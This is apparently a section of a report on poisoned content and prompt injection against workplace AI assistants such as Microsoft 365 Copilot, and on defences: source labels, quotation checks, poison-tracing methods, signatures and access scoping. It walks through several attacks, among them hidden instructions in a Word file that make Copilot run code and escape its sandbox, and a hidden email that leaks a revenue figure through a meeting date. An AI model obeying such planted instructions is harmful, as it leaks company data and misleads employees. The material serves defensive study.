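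PromptArmor finished testing before Slack AI began to read files. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, the researchers warned that a PDF could carry the same kind of instructions. They had not demonstrated this, but if it worked, the attacker would no longer need an account, only an employee willing to upload a document from outside.

### ChatMate

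The ChatMate attack requires more action from the employee than the email attacks do, but it lets the attacker do more. Researchers at Rubrik, a data security company, presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes a Word document with invisible instructions. When an employee uploaded it for a routine task, the assistant ran code that the attacker had supplied. The code then exploited further flaws to escape from its sandbox to a server with internet access.

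That connection let an attacker using ChatMate type prompts into the employee's live session and read the answers, with the employee's access to company data. The attacker could follow up on anything interesting, whereas EchoLeak's instructions had to be written in advance.

A file uploaded directly to a chat falls outside the definition of knowledge-base poisoning, as does text pasted from a website. Fiehler argues that a hostile email or shared file could in theory start the same chain, which would make it a poisoning attack that needs no upload. ReLeak makes this more plausible, since one of its emails got Copilot to run code.

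The assistant was Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaws well before publication and paid the researchers $48,000. One flaw was in Microsoft's cloud infrastructure and unrelated to language models, so fixing it closed this escape route but couldn't make Copilot better at recognising hidden instructions.

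### How quickly vendors fixed the flaws

Vendors often respond to these findings by pointing out that they have already fixed the problems. The published dates show roughly how long the fixes took. Where a source gives only a month or a range of dates, the time given is a range or an estimate.

| Attack | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | Up to about five months |
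| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About seven weeks |
| GeminiJack | June 2025 | By November 2025 | About five months |
| ChatMate, sandbox flaw | 10 February 2026 | 19 March 2026 | Five weeks |
| ChatMate, server flaw | 10 February 2026 | Mid-April 2026 | Nine weeks |
| ReLeak, code | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 4 to 7 weeks |
| ReLeak, generated files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 12 to 15 weeks |
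| ReLeak, images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |

Only some of these fixes were quick by one possible measure, the 90 days (nearly 13 weeks) first agreed for the Word attack. The fixes for ShadowLeak, both ChatMate flaws and the ReLeak code attack took less time than that, while the fix for GeminiJack took considerably longer. The fixes for the other two ReLeak attacks may have taken more or less than 90 days, depending on when in the three-week range Cato reported each one.

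Anyone else who discovered the flaw during those weeks could have used it, and customers couldn't protect themselves against an attack they hadn't heard of. But a fix on the vendor's servers reaches every customer at once, whereas ordinary software flaws often stay open for months because companies are slow to install fixes.

Vendors and researchers also disagree on how serious the flaws are. SearchLeak was labelled "critical", but Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, a medium rating, because the victim had to click a link. The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, a high rating, because it judged that the attack needed no user interaction.

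By the same kind of score, EchoLeak received 9.3, ChatMate 8.8 and ReLeak's code attack 8.6. Microsoft rated the ReLeak attack "critical", while Rubrik lists ChatMate as "high" even though its score is higher. The labels are therefore a poor way to rank the attacks. Each score covers a single flaw, so the scores can't show that attackers can keep using the same way in after each repair.

### Evidence of use outside the laboratory

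None of the vendors or discoverers has reported a victim of these attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. Ravia goes further, writing that Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected. Faisal and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) both report that Cato knows of no real-world use of ReLeak.

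Some coverage can make researchers' demonstrations sound like real attacks. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes ReLeak to hackers in its headline and calls it a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". Cato's researchers built the three attacks, and Microsoft had fixed them all before Cato published. Fiehler's article on ChatMate ends with a stranger being "identified and expelled", though the only intruders in that case were Rubrik's own researchers.

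Academic titles can mislead in the same way. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the exploit the first "real-world" one of its kind, meaning that it worked on a commercial product and not just in an experimental system. The OECD's AI incident monitor classified another flaw, GeminiJack, inconsistently. *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (OECD, 2025) collects news articles about the flaw and explains how the monitor classified each. One explanation calls the flaw a hazard because nobody had reported any harm, while another treats the leak as harm that had already happened.

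The lack of known victims is good evidence that these particular attacks weren't widespread, but weaker evidence that nobody used them. SiliconANGLE reports that EchoLeak gave neither users nor administrators any visible sign of a leak. A customer would probably have had to rely on the vendor to find one, and a vendor can find only leaks that left traces in its records. Traffic through Microsoft's own services should at least leave traces that Microsoft can search.

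That reasoning doesn't apply to false content. An outsider who emails a false price list or a forged hotel policy takes no data out of the company, so the vendor's network records would look normal. An employee who noticed the wrong answer would be more likely to blame the assistant or an old file than an attacker. Statements that no customer lost data therefore don't show how many customers received a planted answer.

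Real email contains some attempts to influence assistants, since Microsoft's 2026 count of memory-poisoning links came from email traffic. Those links required a click, so the count doesn't measure how often outsiders send emails designed for an assistant to retrieve.

The Next Web's *Microsoft 365 Copilot SearchLeak one click data exfiltration* describes a pattern across EchoLeak, SearchLeak and Reprompt, an earlier link attack on the consumer version of Copilot. SearchLeak and Reprompt began with a link, so they are weak evidence about planted content. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, GeminiJack and ReLeak are stronger evidence of a pattern because all four used email that the assistant read during its normal work. They show that outsiders could repeatedly get instructions into leading products, but not how many outsiders have tried.

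## What showing the source does and does not do

Most assistants link their answers to sources, and vendors advise users to check those sources. This advice relies on people being able to spot a planted item once they see where an answer came from. Provenance display shows the reader part of an item's history, such as who wrote it, who last changed it and when.

### Citations from the model and labels from the application

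When the model writes a citation, it generates the link the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so the link can be wrong, missing or invented. The application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, can instead add a label from stored records. It has a record of which passages it retrieved and can look up each one's author, date and last editor. If the false hotel memo arrived by email, the application could show the sender's address and an "outside the organisation" mark next to the 400-euro limit.

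*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how model-written citations failed at Bloomberg, a financial data and news company. In a month-long pilot, 55 employees asked an assistant roughly 4,000 questions. The assistant sometimes invented links or cited real documents that didn't contain the claim. Other citations led to long documents in which the relevant passage was hard to find. The researchers then gave about 500 of the questions to two open models, using two different prompts to request citations. Depending on the model and prompt, 18 to 54 per cent of the answers cited at least one document that the system had not retrieved.

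One remedy has the application check the model's quotations. The model first copies out relevant passages word for word, and ordinary code compares each run of five words with the source document. If more than 70 per cent of the runs match, the code keeps the passage. If fewer match, it keeps only the matching part. If none match, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and drops it if it isn't there. The model then writes the answer from the remaining passages. With this method, no answer cited a document that the system had not retrieved, and the average response took about 12 seconds instead of 10.

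The false hotel memo would pass this check because it contains the 400-euro limit. The check catches the model's mistakes about its sources, but it doesn't test whether a source is true.

### Five premises

Showing the source protects an employee from a poisoned item only if all of these premises hold:

1. The answer names every item that shaped it.
2. Text in the item cannot change or remove the item's label.
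3. The reader looks at the label or opens the source.
4. The reader can tell a bad source from a good one.
5. The reader does so before acting on the answer.

Let p₁ be the chance that the first premise holds, p₂ the chance that the second holds if the first does, and so on. The chance that the display protects the reader is then:

P(protected) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The product can't be larger than its smallest factor, so if only one reader in ten looks at the source, showing it protects at most one in ten, however good the labels are.

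### Sources that the answer leaves out

A list of citations is often incomplete. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands become visible in AI search, refers to an audit that distinguished the pages assistants apparently visited from those they cited, and warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what the system retrieved. A planted email might also change the wording of the assistant's next search without any of its text appearing in the answer, and a saved memory may have no document to link to.

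The application could instead list every passage it sent to the model. This would solve the problem for documents, but after several searches the list might be too long to be useful. Such a list would suit an investigator better than an employee booking a hotel. Kabra and colleagues' method gives a shorter list because the final answer draws only on the checked passages. But a planted instruction could still affect which passages the model copies out.

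### Labels that an attacker can change

Planted text can remove citations that the model writes, as it did in the ConfusedPilot tests, but not labels that the application adds, because the model doesn't produce those labels.

The attacker may still control some of what the label shows. Whoever writes a file chooses its title and can usually edit the author's name in its properties, and anyone can choose the display name on their email account. Vendors can make the label largely reliable by using details that the system records itself, such as which account saved the file and when. This also helps when an attacker embeds a fake document inside a real one. The model might cite the fake document's title, but the application would label the whole passage with the real file and the account that last changed it.

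### How often people look

Experiments and browsing records show that people seldom open the sources of AI answers, though they say they check the answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Almost 95 per cent said they verified answers some of the time, which could mean once a day or once a year. Another 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did.

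*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people check citations and how citations affect trust. Each of 303 paid participants asked a chatbot ten questions and was randomly assigned to receive answers with zero, one or five citations. Some saw relevant citations, while others saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants could point the mouse at a citation to see its web address, but they checked citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8 per cent. Citations still increased trust in the answers, even when they were random, so a source that nobody reads can make a false answer more convincing. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

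Clicks are rarer still in everyday web searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked one of its sources in about 1 per cent of visits. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the summaries in April. Many searches are trivial, so people had little reason to check the sources.

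People don't seem to check sources much more when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 students this task with nine assistants. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but pointed at only about 22 per cent of them and clicked about 12 per cent. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the larger studies.

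There is much less evidence from workplaces. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on AI systems that organisations provide, including knowledge tools for employees, and found few direct studies in real settings. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2025), 16 product managers tried an assistant for analysing data. Twelve agreed that showing sources increased their trust in its answers, and four read the source data. Bloomberg later used its improved assistant with more than 200 employees for five months. Kabra and colleagues report those employees' ratings and how many kept using it, but not how often they opened a source.

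Employees may check answers more often than people searching the web, because they could lose their job over a mistake. But checking also depends on the question. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify an answer based on what was at stake, and some didn't check simple facts. A hotel limit is a simple fact, and Korn's attacks worked best on questions with short factual answers.

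An "outside the organisation" label inside the answer might reach readers who never click through to the source. The closest evidence is an experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 people, some of whom saw source icons beneath a chatbot's answer. Labels showing sources or the AI's confidence had a small effect on people's first impressions of the answer. The icons did not warn that a source came from an outsider, so a clear warning might work better.

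A low checking rate also looks less hopeless when many colleagues receive the same false answer. If each has a 9.8 per cent chance of checking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten checks is:

1 − 0.902¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

For 20 colleagues it is about 87 per cent. One person who recognises the false memo and reports it can protect everyone who asks later, though not those who have already acted on the answer. Showing sources may therefore do more for the organisation than for any one reader.

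### Telling a bad source from a good one

Blanchard and colleagues found that people rely less on wrong answers that come with sources. In the studies they reviewed, most errors were the AI system's own, so a source could reveal that the answer was wrong. But a poisoned source contains the same error as the answer. A careful employee who opens the false memo finds the 400-euro limit exactly as the assistant reported it, and has to judge the memo by its origin.

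The table assumes that the label is accurate and that the employee reads it.

| How the false limit got in | What the label shows | Is it a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Email from a stranger | An outside address | Yes, for a question about internal policy |
| File from a guest | The guest's name and company | Probably |
| Memo by a colleague in sales | The colleague's name | Only if the reader knows that finance sets the limit |
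| Edit to a genuine finance memo | The original author, and perhaps the last editor | Only if it shows the editor and the name is unexpected |
| Memo from a hijacked finance account | A finance employee's name | No |
| False figure copied into an honest colleague's report | The honest colleague's name | No |

If an attacker steals a finance employee's password and saves a memo from that account, the system records the employee as the author. The record identifies the correct account but can't show who was using it. Copying also hides where information came from. In the self-copying attack on Word, the label correctly names the honest colleague who wrote the report but doesn't show where the false limit came from.

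In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested altered entries on AI agents that answered questions about software using a database of 42 million linked entries. In one scenario, the attacker changed an existing entry so that it falsely reported a security flaw as repaired. The entry kept its legitimate origin, and the models accepted it almost every time, even when the history of changes was preserved. People might do better than the models, but only if they compare an entry with its earlier versions. In the main test, which used invented entries, nine models accepted the false claims in all 269 valid trials when the question directed them to the data, but in only 3 to 55 per cent of trials when the question was open-ended.

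An employee may find it easier to judge a source when other evidence appears beside it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with several kinds of AI help. Showing them the evidence and search results without the AI's verdict was the only kind that made them more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. For the hotel question, an assistant could show the finance department's memo next to the false one for the employee to compare. This works only if the search finds a genuine memo and the employee is allowed to read it.

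Accurate labels are most useful against outsiders. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ReLeak all began with email. If an assistant clearly marked outside email, a false policy from a stranger would be much less believable. The attacker would then need a colleague's account or a colleague who copies the false text, both of which are harder to get than an email address.

### Looking before acting

Planted instructions can take effect before anyone can check the source. In EchoLeak, the browser sent out the private data while loading the answer, so even a perfect source label would have appeared too late. An agent that books the hotel on its own may finish before the employee reads anything.

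False content usually leaves more time to check, because the employee has to read the limit and then book a room. But people skip checks when they are busy. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed would click on a source, but probably not when in a rush. In their survey, 52 per cent said one reason they check is to make sure information is accurate before sharing it, so checks may catch some false answers before they spread to colleagues.

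The application could show the source on the screen where an employee confirms a payment or booking. The employee would then see it before acting, but only for actions taken through the assistant. This can't help an employee who reads the limit and then phones the hotel to book.

### Tracing a wrong answer afterwards

Provenance is also useful to investigators, who have more time and a reason to be suspicious. Suppose an accountant notices the 400-euro claims a month later. If the system kept records, investigators could find the memo, see which account saved it and look for other files from that account. They could also identify everyone whose answers drew on the memo.

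*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* proposes a log of the sources behind each answer from a medical AI system. Each entry would contain the question, the identifiers of the retrieved documents, the passages behind each claim and a reference to the answer. The system would also store a hash of the entry, a digital fingerprint computed from its contents, in a ledger shared by authorised institutions. Investigators could then detect later changes to the log, because an edited entry would no longer match its stored hash.

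A log can show that ten passages reached the model, but not which of them caused the wrong answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, developed a method for finding out, called RAGOrigin. It starts when a user reports a wrong answer:

1. The system ranks all passages by their similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five.
2. It gives the groups to the model one at a time, starting with the best matches, and notes whether each reproduces the wrong answer. It stops when half of the groups tested so far have failed to do so, which usually leaves a few dozen candidate passages.
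3. It gives each candidate three scores: how similar its embedding is to the question's, how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question.
4. It puts the scores on a common scale and averages them, then splits the candidates into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. It treats the high-scoring group as poison.

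Zhang and colleagues tested this with nine attacks on five question sets, with collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The attacker planted five passages for each question. The method wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the genuine candidates and missed less than 1 per cent of the planted ones. Removing the flagged passages cut the attacks' success rates from between 69 and 100 per cent to at most 1 per cent. Each trace took about two seconds on a powerful server and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees.

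An earlier method, RAGForensics, asked a language model to judge which passages were poisoned. It did well against attacks meant to produce false answers. But on two of the question sets, it missed 54 to 87 per cent of the passages planted by four attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer, because instructions in those passages also misled the judging model. RAGOrigin avoids this by measuring probabilities instead of asking a model to judge.

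RAGOrigin depends on someone honestly reporting a wrong answer, and an employee who believes the 400-euro limit has no reason to report it. The method also traces what caused a wrong answer but not whether anyone intended it, so it would probably flag an outdated memo that produced the wrong limit as readily as a planted one. Someone would still have to find out why the memo was there.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, tried to detect poisoning before the model answers. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each word in a retrieved passage pushes the model towards beginning a confident answer, by calculating how much a small change to the word's embedding would change the probability of that beginning. TRACE collects the influential words that recur in several passages, then repeats the measurement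 with those words as the expected answer. If influential words again recur across passages, it warns of poisoning. The words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88 per cent of attacks across three small models and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of clean questions. The false-alarm rate rose to 39 per cent on 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the same answer. This is a serious weakness for a company, where several documents may correctly repeat the same hotel limit.

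The tests of TRACE used PoisonedRAG with five planted passages per question, which suits a method that looks for repetition. TRACE would probably miss a single false memo, because the memo's influential words need not appear anywhere else. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a vendor could run it on its own closed model but a customer couldn't.

### Signed provenance

An attacker who can edit the provenance records can mislead both readers and investigators. Digital signatures make such changes detectable. The finance department would use a secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of its memo, and anyone with the matching public key could check it. If someone changed 180 euros to 400, the check would fail. An outsider without the secret key couldn't sign a memo as the finance department.

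Xu and colleagues propose two related schemes for RAG. D-RAG spreads provenance records and access control across several parties so that no single party controls them. Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to link an answer to the evidence behind it, so a reader could check that the answer came from particular documents without relying on the sources the model lists.

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true. The saleswoman in the ConfusedPilot tests could have validly signed her false report with her own key. An attacker who takes over an account may be able to sign with its owner's key, and an honest colleague will sign a report without knowing that it contains a copied falsehood. Signatures would still stop an attacker from forging finance's name or changing its memo unnoticed, and make it harder for the saleswoman to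 deny writing the report.

### How little research starts at the source

Few researchers work on these protections. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers papers up to the end of April 2026. Of its 64 attack papers, 42 study attacks that poison content before retrieval, but only four of its 56 defence papers deal mainly with that stage.

| Main purpose of the defence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Protecting or tracing content at the source | 4 |
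| Making the search harder to manipulate | 12 |
| Limiting harm after retrieval | 21 |
| Access control and confidentiality | 19 |

Of the four papers, only D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers are mainly about securing provenance before any harm is done. RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?* trace poison afterward. Xu and colleagues counted each paper once, by its main purpose, so others may deal with provenance in passing. The count also covers only papers, so it leaves out ordinary administration, such as removing a guest's right to edit a shared folder, which can keep out a false memo.

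## Limiting what the assistant reads and whose content it uses

Access scoping limits the sources an assistant may use. A simple form is removing a guest's right to edit a folder. Depending on what the limit is based on, scoping can keep a false memo out of an answer even if nobody has noticed that the memo is false.

| Scoping by | The assistant uses an item only if | Does it stop a false memo in a folder the whole company can open? |
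|---|---|---|
| Reader | The person asking may open it | No |
| Everyone who will see the output | All of them may open it | No, if they all work for the company |
| Writer or origin | It comes from an approved person or organisation | Yes, unless the memo's author is approved |
| Place or task | It is in a place approved for that kind of question | Yes, unless the folder is approved |

### Where to check the reader's permissions

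Scoping by reader is permission trimming. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to do it:

- **During the search.** When the rules change, the system has to update the permissions stored with every passage they affect.
- **In separate collections.** Each group's documents have their own index. This gives the strongest isolation, but each extra group adds cost, and a search can't cover two collections at once.
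- **After the search.** This is the easiest method to build and the weakest, because one faulty filter lets forbidden text reach the model.

Checking after the search can also keep useful passages out of the results. Arceo and Narsing tested a system that fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then removed the forbidden ones. No forbidden text got through, but the share of relevant passages that reached the top five fell from 100 per cent with 100 passages in the index to 10 per cent with 1,000 and 0.2 per cent with 50,000.

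*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of assistants' saved memories, found no such loss. Its system fetched 20 items at a time and the test included only eight distracting items, so the permitted items always fit. In a large company, the forbidden items would usually far outnumber the 20 places.

A permission check that runs after the search may reveal the text it removes. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes attacks that reconstructed restricted text from such systems. The attacks worked best when the attacker could send any query directly to the database. Employees normally reach the database through an assistant, and the paper leaves open whether the attacks would work that way. Separate indexes would prevent the attacks, but the organization would have to run several of them.

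Arceo and Narsing stopped all leaks with a check run by the user's own software, but they recommend running it on the server because someone who tampers with the user's software can skip it. The check itself added about 19 milliseconds, while moving the whole exchange to the server added about three seconds.

### What the leakage figures measure

In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and sorted them by what each experiment measured. They conclude that checking permissions late is far riskier than checking early, and that fixed rules work better than models that judge what is sensitive. The underlying studies support these conclusions, but some of the figures mean less than they seem to.

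*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared filtering in application code with filtering inside the database over 1,000 queries. With simulated bugs in the application code, two queries (0.2 per cent) returned another group's documents. Filtering inside the database reduced this to zero. The 0.2 per cent depends on which bugs the researchers chose to simulate, so it is not an estimate of how often real systems leak.

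The zero is also weak evidence on its own, because a system that leaked on 0.2 per cent of queries would have about a 14 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 queries without a leak (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). The better argument for database rules is that the database can apply them to every query automatically. Budigi and Sirigiri's sample query doesn't show this, because the permission condition is written into the query, and a programmer could forget to include it.

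Arceo and Narsing's result is much clearer. Nearly all of their 300 test queries leaked forbidden documents without a permission check, and none did with one. They also typed 90 prompt injections into the system, such as claims to be an administrator. Between 62 and 80 per cent of these returned forbidden documents without the check, but none did with it, because the search gave the model only what the user was allowed to read.

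In *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, by Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), a confidentiality filter caught 100 of the 101 sensitive questions that named a project. Its overall recall, the share of all sensitive questions it caught, was 74.35 per cent, which implies that it caught only about 42 of the 90 that didn't name one, or 47 per cent. The survey reports 74.35 per cent as the recall for questions without project names, but that figure covers both kinds.

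Byun and colleagues built that filter for the car industry to decide whether an engineer's question was safe to send to an outside model, not to control who could read documents. An expert caught 76.44 per cent on the mixed set, little better than the filter, so the task was hard for people too.

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison, using spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons in place of company files. Each user had a role, such as wizard or cleric, and was allowed to ask only about that role's spells. A language model that judged each request and answer was right 75 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A plain filter that matched roles to labels on the documents was right 90 to 92 per cent of the time. Some of the filter's errors occurred because the answering model drew on its training instead of the documents, which no document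 filter can prevent.

### Checking everyone who will see the output

A reader-based check can pass even when the answer goes to someone else. *Position*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, gives the example of Bob, who can email Alice but can't open her files. Bob's email asks for a meeting and contains hidden instructions to look up a project's revenue and propose the date that matches it. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it finds revenue of $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the reply, revealing the revenue to Bob.

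Alice is allowed to read the revenue figure, so permission trimming doesn't filter it out. A filter that scans outgoing text for secrets would find only a date. Bhatt and colleagues point out that Alice's manager might make the same request for good reasons, so the text of the request can't show whether it is hostile. Checking whether Bob is allowed to know the answer can settle that.

Their solution is to check the permissions of every participant before the model receives anything. If V is everyone who will see the output, the condition for using a document becomes:

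{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(v, d) = permit for every v in V}

Each extra recipient can only shrink the set of documents the assistant may use. If Bob copies in a colleague, that set includes only what all three can read. In a shared document, V includes everyone who can open it. When a document fails the test, the assistant asks Alice for explicit consent to use it or, if it sends emails without her review, leaves it out.

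This would stop Bob's attack even if the model followed the hidden instructions, which is an advantage over filters that try to recognise them. It is most inconvenient when Bob works elsewhere, because there may be almost nothing that both he and Alice can read. The assistant would then need Alice's consent to consult an internal price list when replying to a customer. A request to use the revenue report in an email about a meeting should make her suspicious, but she might approve it out of habit if she sees such requests all day.

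The rule also covers only the output's intended recipients. In EchoLeak, the employee was the only participant and the data left through an image address, so checking the participants would have found nothing wrong. Microsoft applies a related rule in Copilot Tuning, its service for training models on company documents, by letting only people allowed to read all the training documents use the resulting model. Bhatt and colleagues don't name a product that applies the rule to retrieval.

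### Why a planted file passes these checks

These studies test whether people can read content they aren't allowed to see, and none of the attackers in Arceo and Narsing's tests plants a document. Even a system with no leaks would retrieve the false hotel memo from a folder open to the whole company whenever the memo ranked high enough.

Mu and colleagues make the same point about injected instructions, which can sit in a low-sensitivity document that anyone may open. In their survey, Liu and colleagues separate 26 papers that mainly measure access from 47 that mainly measure whether the system resists manipulation or credits its sources correctly. They warn that blocking unauthorised retrieval does not show what happens when the user is authorised. They are writing about copyright, but the warning applies equally to poisoning.

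Permission trimming during the search might occasionally help the false memo. If the memo ranks sixth and the employee isn't allowed to read two of the passages above it, removing them moves the memo to fourth, within the top five.

Tighter reading permissions help indirectly. They limit what an attacker can steal through a planted instruction, and they leave fewer shared locations in an employee's searches, so fewer people can add content to the results. Restricting what the attacker can read is less useful, because in the ConfusedPilot tests, limiting the attacker to half of the honest documents only slowed the attack.

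### Choosing sources by writer

A source allowlist names the people, sites or organisations whose content an assistant may use. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists allowlists among the defences for RAG, but notes that systems can lose track of where a text came from during the search. An embedding represents a passage's meaning and doesn't record who wrote it, so the application has to keep that information with the passage.

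Even with good records, it can be hard to decide who wrote a file. Suppose a colleague creates a travel guide and a guest later changes the hotel limit in it. A rule based on the file's creator would accept the change. If the rule used the last editor instead, it would catch the change only until a colleague fixed a typo and became the last editor. Excluding every file a guest has ever edited would be safe, but would remove much of what a joint project produces.

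A milder approach is to rank content by origin without excluding any of it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) scores each retrieved document by its source, its agreement with the other documents and its relevance, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × agreement + 0.20 × relevance

An approved source scores 1 and an unknown one 0.5, and this score has a weight of 0.45. Relevance has the lowest weight, 0.20, because attackers tune their text to increase it. A finance memo from an approved source gets at least 0.45, even if nothing else supports it. An email from an unknown sender that matches the question perfectly but agrees with no other document gets 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.425, so it ranks below the memo.

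The margin is small, and several planted emails that agree with one another could reverse the order, since each would score 0.775 with full agreement. The experiments also gave the system an unrealistic advantage, because the planted documents carried a label that marked them as poisoned and lowered their source score to 0.1. A company has no such label for a false memo it hasn't discovered. The scoring also starts only after the search has chosen its top results by similarity, so it can't recover a finance memo that the search missed.

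In 2026, Microsoft introduced Authoritative Sites, a commercial version of ranking by origin. Administrators can mark up to 100 SharePoint sites as official, and Microsoft labels their content "From your organization" in Copilot's search and ranks it higher. Previously, Copilot had no basis for preferring one site's copy of a file over another's, according to *SharePoint Online Gets Authoritative Sites* (2026), an article for administrators from Office 365 for IT Pros.

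Marking the finance department's site would help the true hotel memo reach the model and give employees a useful clue. But the model may still receive the false memo, and in the ToxicRAG experiments, a planted passage could succeed without ranking first.

### Counting the possible writers

Limiting the assistant to certain locations avoids having to work out who wrote each file, because a site's permissions already determine who can edit it. For example, suppose an employee's assistant can use files that the firm's 400 other employees and 60 guests can edit, along with a mailbox that anyone can email. The firm then narrows the assistant's sources one step at a time.

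| What the assistant may use | Possible writers | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| Files and the mailbox | No limit | Nothing |
| Files only | 460 | Answers based on email, such as a customer's latest request |
| Files that guests can't edit | 400 | Partners' quotes and plans, and perhaps whole project sites |
| A policy site with five editors | 5 | Everything except official policy |

The first step removes the most writers, but it may also remove a sales team's main reason for having the assistant. Blocking only outside email would be less disruptive, because the assistant could still read colleagues' messages. It would still leave 460 possible writers, since those colleagues can already edit files.

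Removing the guests' content excludes only 60 of the 460 writers, but those 60 work for other organisations, whose security the firm doesn't control and whose interests may differ from its own.

Using only the policy site works for a question about the hotel limit, but not for one about what a customer ordered. The assistant therefore has to recognise which questions are about policy, or the employee has to choose a separate assistant for them. "What's the hotel limit in Berlin?" is easy to classify. "Plan my trip to Berlin" is harder, because the answer may include a hotel limit even though the request doesn't mention one.

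### Hijacked accounts and careless copying

Some risk remains even if only five people can write what the assistant reads. Suppose attackers have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over each account in a given year. The chance that they take over at least one of n accounts that year is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 37 per cent for 460 accounts, 33 per cent for 400 and 0.5 per cent for five.

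The last figure is probably too low, because an attacker who knows where policy answers come from would concentrate on those five people. A false memo from one of their accounts would also be more convincing than one from a stranger. TriShieldRAG would give the memo the full source score, so its scoring step would never drop it. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) cites a test on numerical claims in which an insider with valid credentials succeeded as often against a provenance-only defence as against no defence.

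Even when only a few people can edit a source, they may copy false information into it. Suppose an editor updating the travel policy asks an ordinary assistant, which still searches everything, for the current Berlin limit. The assistant finds the false memo, and the editor copies 400 euros into the official policy. Any answer about the Berlin limit drawn from the policy site is now wrong, although no attacker has touched the site. Requiring a second editor to check each change against the original decision would catch many such mistakes and would also stop an attacker with one stolen password from changing the policy alone.

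### Administrators' settings in late 2026

Microsoft's settings for Copilot show how these ideas work in practice. Several have similar names, and most of them exist to prevent oversharing.

| Setting | Status in December 2026 | What it does | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| External email rule | Public preview, off by default | Stops Copilot using email from outside domains | Reading by the assistant |
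| Restricted Content Discovery | Available, off by default | Hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot and company-wide search | Reading by the assistant |
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Closed to new users, ends 31 January 2027 | Limits company-wide search to listed sites, with exceptions | Reading by the assistant |
| Restricted Access Control | Available | Lets only named groups open a site | Access by people, including outside writers |
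| Sharing and editing rights | Available | Decide whether guests can open or change files | Outside writing |
| Sensitivity-label rules | Available | Stop Copilot using the content of items with chosen labels | Oversharing only |
| Authoritative Sites | Available | Ranks content from chosen sites higher | None, since it excludes nothing |

**The external email rule** is the most direct defence against email attacks such as EchoLeak and ReLeak. It compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own. Asböck explains in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that the rule does not inspect the message itself. An attacker therefore can't get past it by rewording the instructions. The rule also applies to email that arrived before the administrator turned it on, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing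 External Email* (2026). Employees can still read external messages in their inboxes.

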